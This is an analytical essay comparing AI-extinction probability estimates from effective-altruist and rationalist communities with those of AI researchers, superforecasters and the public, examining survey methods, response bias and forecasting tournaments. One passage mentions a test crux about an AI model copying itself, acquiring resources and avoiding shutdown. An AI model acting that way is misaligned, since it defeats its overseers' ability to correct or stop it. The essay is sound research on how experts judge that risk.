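In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, and 15% did. The invitation said the topic was the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Grace considers a worst case in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least worried. The true median would then be the current 45th-percentile answer, which is also 5%.

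Grace's calculation covers only people who started the survey, and the other 85% of those invited never did. When she presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the EA Forum, a commenter called lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a rough calculation. About 40% of respondents had given extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 20%. He thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI.

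He is probably right about that, but a much smaller effect would be enough to move the median. On the question about five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. If exactly half of the researchers on the mailing list hold that view, they would need to be only about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, for example at rates of 17% and 13%, to make up 57.8% of respondents. Any stronger effect would put the true median below 5%. It would probably still be a few per cent, since even a threefold effect would mean that almost a third of researchers give that outcome at least a 5% chance.

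There is some direct evidence on how strong the effect was. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9%. She says this wasn't a careful experiment. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues report that most of the groups they checked replied at similar rates. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to reply and gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

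The most useful check concerns people who had barely considered the subject. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was again 5%. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire out of fear of AI, so the 5% doesn't seem to depend on a worried minority. The same result makes the 5% weaker evidence about the risk itself, because many of the people behind it were making up their minds as they typed. (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.)

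Some of the respondents must be members of the two communities, since many members publish machine-learning papers and AI Impacts didn't try to exclude them. Grace thinks that safety researchers are more likely than others to take part, but that there are few of them. As a rough upper limit on their share of respondents, she uses the 10.3% who said they had given the social effects of such machines "a great deal" of thought.

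Even if all of those people are members and all of them gave answers above the median, removing them would again leave the median at what is now the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. If the members in the sample averaged 34%, like the attendees of the 2026 Summit, removing them would lower the mean on the main question from 16.2% to about 14%. Including members therefore can't make the gap look much smaller than it is, unless many respondents count as members by a looser measure, such as reading Astral Codex Ten, without having any special interest in the subject.

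It is harder to tell whether other selection effects raise or lower estimates of risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This optimism might lower the estimates, but it might equally raise them, since someone who doubts that AI will ever be very powerful has little reason to fear it.

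Researchers' opinions may also have changed since 2023. In that year's survey, 35% of respondents said a slower rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said a faster one would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This is only weak evidence of a change, because preferring a slower rate isn't the same as favouring a halt, and the two samples may differ. If researchers have become more worried, comparing community members in 2026 with outsiders in 2023 overstates the gap between them.

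### Naming the top worry and stating a probability

In March 2026 a team at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which it believes is the largest so far. The team thought a few powerful voices dominated public debate about AI with extreme promises and threats, and wanted to know whether researchers agreed with them. Most earlier surveys had asked for predictions, but this one asked mainly about attitudes. 3% of respondents named existential risk as the one thing that worried them most.

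This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because the 3% is the share of researchers who name existential risk as their top worry, while the 5% is the median probability of extinction. For example, a hundred researchers could all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but only three might name it as their top worry because the other 97 worry more about AI spreading convincing political lies widely, which they think is almost certain. The share could still be 3% if the median were 20%.

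The AI Impacts respondents seem to think this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. People with those views could easily put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name something else as their main concern.

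The 3% raises doubt about how seriously researchers take their own 5%. In expected deaths, a 5% chance of extinction outweighs almost any everyday harm. Some researchers may worry more about harms they can already see, or may think extinction is too far off to be their problem. Others may have written 5% without believing it the way they believe a die has a one in six chance of landing on a four. Neither survey distinguishes between these explanations.

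In 2024, 35% of effective altruists called AI risk a top priority, more than ten times the 3% figure for AI researchers. The comparison is loose, because effective altruists could give their highest rating to several causes and "AI risk" is broader than existential risk. Still, the gap suggests that community members and AI researchers may differ more over how much the danger should matter to them than over how probable it is.

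AI Impacts puts the response rate of the London team's survey at 4%, compared with 15% for its own, and says that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, and the London team had its own view of the public debate. But with such a low response rate, selection could have raised or lowered the 3% figure, so the larger sample alone is not a reason to give it more weight than the AI Impacts figures.

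Experts outside the communities state high probabilities when the event is less extreme. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could revise their answers over several rounds. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, where "catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A very bad year of cybercrime could cause losses that large, so we can infer almost nothing about p(doom) from these figures.

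### How the answer format changes the public's estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, the same as the AI researchers. Others first read examples of unlikely events, including the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the second group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of exactly six would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

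The second group had both the examples and the new format, and the examples alone might account for much of the drop. Reading about lightning strikes suggests to people what sort of number suits a rare event. A box for a percentage also suggests an answer, because most people type whole numbers into it, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1.

Grace doubts that this result undermines her survey. She argues that a respondent who believed the probability was tiny and felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also thinks it would be strange for 5% to be a confused way of saying "almost never" when many other people in the same survey said 10% or 50%. She adds that only one study she knows of has found such an effect, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly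 higher estimates than the rest, but she would expect their estimates to have fallen if comparison with other rare events changed minds.

These points are fair for researchers, who use probabilities at work, but they apply less to the general public. Many people feel that extinction by AI is unlikely but have no number in mind, so their answer depends mostly on the question's format. If so, neither 5% nor 1 in 20 million reflects what the graduates actually believe.

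The measured gap between members and outsiders would depend heavily on the question format. The Summit's median of 25% is five times the graduates' 5%, but five million times 1 in 20 million. Comparing members' percentages with the public's odds could therefore show a huge disagreement that came almost entirely from the questionnaire. Members might also lower their estimates after reading about lightning, although those who have argued about their p(doom) for years would probably change theirs less.

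Polls that offer words instead of numbers can make the public look more worried than members rather than less. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for people to control. "Somewhat likely" ordinarily suggests a probability above 25%, but respondents didn't have to say what they meant by it, and choosing it from a short list takes less thought than writing down a probability.

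*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a discussion at Harvard University. Before the discussion, they answered a version of the main AI Impacts question by choosing from ranges of probability. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was about 50%. The paper attributes the difference from the AI researchers' 5% partly to self-selection, and also to the change in format, an added condition that AI development continues unimpeded, and more than two years of AI progress. Attendees did not have to belong to either community, but people who choose to attend a discussion of existential risk from AI are a poor sample of outsiders.

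### Matching members with outsiders

The AI Impacts surveys are the best available match for the surveys of members, because their questions concern a similar event and respondents answered with percentages. The table pairs each member figure with the closest outsider question. The last row uses means because there is no published median for the members' answers.

| Members | Outsiders | Main mismatches | Ratio |
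|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Summit: extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause. Median 25% | Grace and colleagues, 2023: extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years. Median 5% | Members counted every cause. Outsiders had a deadline about 23 years later. Over two years between the surveys | 5 |
| Bensinger, 2021: drastic loss of the future's value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended. Median 30% | Grace and colleagues, 2023: extinction or severe disempowerment because people can't control AI. Median 10% | Members judged a wider range of bad outcomes. Two years between the surveys | 3 |
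| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020: existential catastrophe due to AI. Median 10% | Grace and colleagues, 2023: extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. Median 5% | Members' event included futures in which people survive but use AI badly. Members chose from a list with many small options. Three years between the surveys | 2 |
| October 2022 community survey: AI catastrophe, given that the AI is invented. Mean 42% | AI Impacts, 2022: extremely bad outcome, given machines that outperform people at every task. Mean 14% | Means, not medians. Only 37 members. Outsiders divided 100% among five outcomes | 3 |

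Members' estimates are two to five times as high as outsiders' in every row, but most of the mismatches between the questions exaggerate the difference. The Summit's attendees could include pandemics and nuclear war in their estimates, and the second and third rows cover a broader range of events for members than for outsiders. The list of small options in the third row, however, probably lowered the members' median. As with the two 2021 surveys of safety professionals, wording alone could produce a ratio of two or three in any one row. It is less likely to explain why all four rows agree, but because it mostly inflates the difference, the true ratio could well be closer to two than to five.

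The two groups also overlap a good deal. About a quarter of the outside AI researchers in the first row gave a figure of roughly 20% or more, while a quarter of the Summit attendees gave 14% or less. The researchers' figure follows from their interquartile range of about 20 percentage points. The lower quartile must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile must lie between 20% and 25%.

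## Forecasting tournaments and panels that asked both groups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put identical questions about human extinction to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so differences in wording can't explain their disagreement. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Many more of the experts had ties to effective altruism, so the tournament also indirectly compares members with outsiders. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed in forecasting record, technical knowledge and reasons for taking part.

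### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, describes its four stages in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone forecast again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing about five million words in all.

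There were 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

For the shorter-range questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards people most, on average, for reporting what they really believe. That doesn't work for 2100, because hardly anyone cares about a small bonus payable in 78 years. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring: participants gave their own view and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers scored those predictions. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public with short-range questions.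 People who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and both did better than people with no incentive. But the 3% and the 0.38% are participants' own views, which Karger says carried no direct reward for accuracy.

Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, but cautions that they aren't necessarily correct. Some participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, complained of hastily written notes and of waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought that some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

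### What the experts and superforecasters disagreed about

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives median forecasts for two events at three dates. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered.

| Event | Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
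| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

"Extinction" here means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The 2026 Summit's question also included permanent disempowerment, which could explain much of the gap between the AI experts' 3% and the Summit's 25%.

The ratios between the two groups' estimates shrink a lot with later deadlines. The superforecasters assigned more than 90% of their estimated extinction risk to the years after 2050, compared with a bit under two thirds for the AI experts. Some of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger would arrive.

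The disagreement is more about AI's economic effects than about when AI becomes capable. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. They were also only 12 years apart on when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers (2038 and 2050). But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%. Superforecasters apparently expected very capable AI within a few decades but thought its effects on the world would be gradual.

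A questionnaire after the tournament helps separate views on AGI's arrival from views on its consequences. Among respondents, the earlier median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were 2% for AI experts and 0.225% for superforecasters. Told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the experts put extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. The ratio between the two groups' figures falls from about nine to six, and then to a little over two. The later questions asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, so some of the superforecasters' rise by 2200 could come from other dangers.

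Much of the teams' debate was about whether AI could kill everyone. Those who gave low forecasts argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves. Those who gave high forecasts listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. These arguments matter far less to someone whose main fear is humanity losing control of the future.

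The two groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among existential risks.

Few participants changed their minds over four months of debate. The median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were initially 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The experts' median may have fallen for reasons other than persuasion. Karger mentions that AI safety was getting more news coverage at the time, and a commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought the final medians were still representative, but called the dropouts a big problem for measuring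 changes of mind.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI is fairly safe until it becomes much more capable than people.

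They also found that these believers overestimated how high other participants' forecasts of long-range AI risk would be. More generally, participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth of these predictors, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.24% for the five AI experts and 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters. If skill at predicting other people's answers carries over to predicting real events, this favours the lower numbers. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants were superforecasters with low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could score well without any insight. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting each other, which might mean only that they belong to a small social group and talk to each other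 a lot.

### The experts' ties to effective altruism

The organisers used the EA Forum to look for experts. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment post there, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. It quoted William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, describing participation as "a very high-impact activity". The organisers also wrote to university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied.

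Analysts then chose 80 experts based on their publications and work history. They classified 32 as AI experts, 12 each as experts on biological and nuclear risk, nine as climate experts and 15 as generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had worked for over 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

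Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was "a very good criticism" to ask who the experts were. He described them as a convenience sample that had more ties to effective altruism than experts in general and was probably younger. He preferred the approach of the AI Impacts surveys, which start from a defined list of authors.

Hadshar breaks the AI forecasts down by expertise and by reciprocal scoring, but not by meetup attendance, so any estimate of how much membership contributed to them has to rest on assumptions. Attendance is only a rough measure of membership, but comparing the forecasts of attendees and non-attendees would still be useful.

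### How much of the gap membership could explain

Suppose that membership is the only thing that matters. Every member, whether an expert or a superforecaster, gives the same probability m, and every non-member gives the same probability n. Treat the medians as if they were means, and apply the 42% to the AI experts. Then:

0.42m + 0.58n = 3%

0.09m + 0.91n = 0.38%

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.33(m − n) = 2.62%, so members would have to be about 7.9 percentage points above non-members. Putting that back into either equation gives m = 7.6% and n = −0.3%. A probability can't be negative, so on these assumptions the difference in membership can't produce the whole gap.

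Membership could account for at most a little over half of the gap in percentage points. The experts' forecast is 7.9 times the superforecasters', but their share of members is only 4.7 times as high (42% against 9%). If members in both groups gave the same forecast, the ratio between the groups' forecasts couldn't exceed 4.7, even if non-members saw no risk at all. In that case, the superforecasters' 0.38% would come entirely from the 9% who were members, each giving 4.2%, and the experts would average about 1.8%.

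For membership to explain the whole gap between the two groups, at least 71% of the AI experts would have to be members (3 ÷ 4.2). For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the required share is only about 51%. For the first-stage extinction forecasts of 6% and 0.5%, no share is large enough. The superforecasters' figure is consistent with members giving at most 5.6%, so even a group made up entirely of members would fall short of 6%.

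The 42%, or about 34 of 80 people, covers experts in every field, and the share among AI experts could be quite different. If 71% of the 32 AI experts were attendees, that would be 23 people, leaving 11 attendees among the other 48. That is possible, but a good number of the 15 generalists were probably attendees too, since they study the questions that effective altruists care about most.

A bigger weakness is that subgroup medians, unlike means, can't be averaged to get the median of the whole group. If 12 (42%) of the 29 AI experts who answered the question about extinction by 2100 were members, and all 12 gave 3% or more, then only three of the 17 non-members need to have given 3% or more for the median, the 15th-highest answer, to be 3%. Non-members could easily include three such people even if most of them were below 0.4%, since answers to questions like this often range over several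 orders of magnitude. With realistic variation, membership alone might therefore produce both medians. The equations rule this out only if the medians are close to the means, which they probably aren't.

The forecasts about nuclear war are a better reason to doubt that membership is the whole explanation. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure of 0.074%. The ratio for AI is almost the same, yet effective altruists aren't known for unusually high estimates of nuclear risk. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over about a century at 0.1%, which is lower than the experts' figure for a narrower event. People who spend their careers on a danger may rate it higher than generalists do, whichever community they belong to. But experts didn't give higher estimates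 for every small risk. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a historical record, at about 0.004%.

Participants who forecast a high risk from AI also tended to forecast a high risk from nuclear weapons and disease. They may believe that civilisation is generally fragile, or expect AI to make the other dangers worse. If people who believe civilisation is fragile are more likely to join effective altruism, membership and high forecasts would be correlated without either causing the other.

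### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some critics thought the tournament had spread its participants' attention over too many subjects, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up on AI alone in April and May 2023. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

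The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Because the organisers picked people for their opposing views, the gap between the two groups can't be used to estimate how far community members differ from outsiders in general. The project is useful for what it showed about why the groups disagreed.

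Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the human population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

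Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210, though many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

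The definition leaves out futures in which people survive in large numbers under the control of AI. One commenter on the report gave extremely bad outcomes in general a similar probability to the concerned group's, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. The organisers had also asked about a milder event, in which more than 60% of people die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the relative gap was considerably narrower for this event but still very large.

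#### Explanations that did badly

The institute found moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with each other's arguments, since both could summarise the other side's case well during the project and in follow-up surveys. Karger saw no sign that spending a thousand hours on the project, instead of fifty to a hundred, would have resolved their disagreement.

Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. In the institute's example of a fairly informative crux, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25%. There is a 20% chance that the crux event happens, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, which would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted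 by their chances, the two later estimates must average 25%, because someone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the expected effect on their views was tiny.

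Events before 2030 could still settle some of the disagreement, because the organisers measured the effect of one crux at a time, and several surprises in the same direction might move people much further. The method also relies on participants knowing how they would react to news, and Karger said he hadn't seen good data on whether people can predict that.

#### Explanations that did better

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

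The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups were much further apart on catastrophe by 2100, where their estimates differed by a factor of about 170. The thousand-year question had a later deadline, but it also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. Some sceptics may have been thinking mostly of a future in which humanity survives but is miserable. In the tournament's follow-up questionnaire, superforecasters tripled their estimate of extinction when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, which suggests that timing accounts for part of the convergence.

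According to the report, the groups differed in four expectations: how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

These disagreements reflected differences in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group looked at what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and reasoned that a more intelligent species tends to harm the others. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. This resembles the contrast between the inside view (estimating from a model of how something would happen) and the outside view (estimating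 from how often similar things have happened). Sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would influence their views.

For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, but says that deference to the group could also play a part. It couldn't separate the two effects in this project.

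Some of the people labelled sceptics also objected to the label. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Skilled forecasters with ties to effective altruism

Comparing superforecasters with AI experts can't separate the effects of forecasting skill and community membership. A better test would compare members and non-members who are equally good at forecasting. The tournament included both, since about eight of its 89 superforecasters (9%) had attended an EA meetup. If those eight gave much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the other 81, skill alone couldn't explain why members are more worried, although eight people are too few to say much about the size of the effect.

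The forecasting group Samotsvety is the best-known example outside the tournament. Its members have excellent records, and several are active in effective altruism. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement observed that Scott Alexander's write-up of his 2023 forecasting contest had singled out Samotsvety for repeated strong performance, along with the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford, a forecaster long involved in effective altruism. All three gave higher estimates of catastrophe or extinction from AI than the average superforecaster.

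The commenter warned that the sample was tiny, that community ties were a confounder, and that people who already had high estimates, including the commenter, were more likely to notice the pattern. These are serious problems, but the example still counts against the theory that only bad forecasters accept high estimates. The Samotsvety forecasters have probably spent longer on AI than most of the tournament's superforecasters and may know more about the technology, so their higher estimates could come from knowledge, community, or both. The tournament had many more forecasters, and it rewarded them for predicting each other's views.

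Metaculus publishes forecasts for similar events. When Hadshar compared them, its forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' 0.38% but below the AI experts' 3%. Its forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity was about 4%, roughly twice the superforecasters' figure and a third of the experts'. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so these figures aren't estimates from effective altruists or rationalists specifically, but they do show that skilled forecasters don't all give the same low estimate.

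Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument gives a rough idea of how large the disagreement is at each step. He put the first four steps at 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14%, and the last two brought the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 down to 5%. If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 61% to give 5%, or 39% to give the superforecasters' 0.38%. The comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters' deadline was 2100 and they were forecasting only extinction. But it makes the thirteenfold disagreement less surprising, since a sceptic could reach 0.38% by thinking each step somewhat less likely than not.

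Some tournament participants borrowed Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers. One of them recalled that about an eighth of their group had done so. The organisers' background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. A participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected that others had treated the best-known figures, Carlsmith's and Ord's 10%, as the highest estimates a sensible person could give. If so, the list may have lowered the forecasts of the most worried participants and raised those of people who would otherwise have given much smaller ones.

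### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

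| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two people who both accept the experts' forecasts for 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, can still reach different overall estimates if they disagree about timelines. Ignoring any scenario in between, someone who gives rapid progress an 80% chance would estimate 8.4%, and someone who gives it a 20% chance would estimate 3.6%, a ratio of 2.3. Members who expect AI to advance quickly could differ from outsiders by this much on timelines alone. The largest ratio these figures allow is five, which occurs when one person is certain of rapid progress and the other is certain of slow progress.

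Even when assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts gave a lower probability than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave, without that assumption, for nearly the same event by 2100. Perhaps the panel includes fewer effective altruists, but the Wave 9 report doesn't break its forecasts down by affiliation. The difference could also come from the mix of professions, the wording of the questions, or changes of mind over almost four years.

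The report compares forecasts of a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. The superforecasters gave this a slightly higher probability than the experts did, whereas in 2022 they gave extinction a lower one. Both groups gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The superforecasters' low forecasts of extinction evidently don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

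## Published lists of named people's estimates

Most people who have heard of p(doom) first saw it in a list of well-known people with a percentage beside each name. The longest such list is in Wikipedia's article "P(doom)", which had 39 names in November 2026. Any editor can add a name by citing a published number, even one from a single tweet, so the list includes people as different as two Nobel laureates, a political live-streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Four of the figures come from interviews with the host of Doom Debates, a podcast on this subject.

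PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* is part of its campaign for a pause in AI development, and the page ends by asking readers to join, whatever their own p(doom). The list ranks people from most to least worried, alongside survey averages and everyday dangers. One comparison is ten trigger pulls in Russian roulette, which would be fatal about 84% of the time if the player spun the cylinder before each pull. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often give no time horizon.

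Scott Alexander included a list of estimates in a March 2023 post on why he was less pessimistic than some. He wanted to show how much worried people disagree with each other, not to compare them with outsiders. The estimates ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for William MacAskill to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Alexander put himself at about 33%. He admitted that the list wrongly implied that everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below, because he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had given a number in public.

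In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) announced a spreadsheet of every estimate he knew of and invited EA Forum readers to suggest more. He had noticed how often people cited an informal 2008 survey of risk researchers, which apparently had only 13 participants and had influenced his own choice of career. He predicted that people would cite Toby Ord's estimates in the same way for another dozen years. Aird took many of his entries from an appendix by Beard and colleagues. Their review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found that people who study existential risk often cite figures from badly applied methods even when more reliable ones exist.

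News outlets published their own lists in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts, all of whom were warning about AI. Axios's list included a sceptic, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun.

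Three reports of Hubinger's tweeted estimate contain different errors, which a list compiled from them could repeat. KEYT, an American local news outlet, reported the figure as under 10%. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) attributed it to Coxon in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave the time frame as "by 2030" instead of the next decade, which shortens it by about six years.

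### Sorting people by their documented ties

The table groups 14 people by their public connections to the two communities, without regard to their estimates. A member is someone who co-founded or worked for one of the communities' organisations, or who calls themselves a member. Advising such an organisation, or leading an institute it funds, counts as "some ties". Each figure is the person's latest estimate, as far as the lists and recent interviews show.

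| Person | Ties | Latest figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Member: founded MIRI | About 100% (2022) | AGI "killing literally everyone" |
| Katja Grace | Member: former MIRI researcher | 19% (2023) | "Doom", including some outcomes short of extinction |
| Scott Aaronson | Member: has called himself a rationalist since 2025 | 5–50% (October 2026) | Humans doom themselves in some way, with AI as one of the causes |
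| Evan Hubinger | Member: former MIRI researcher | Over 10% (September 2026) | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Toby Ord | Member: co-founded Giving What We Can | 10% (2020) | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
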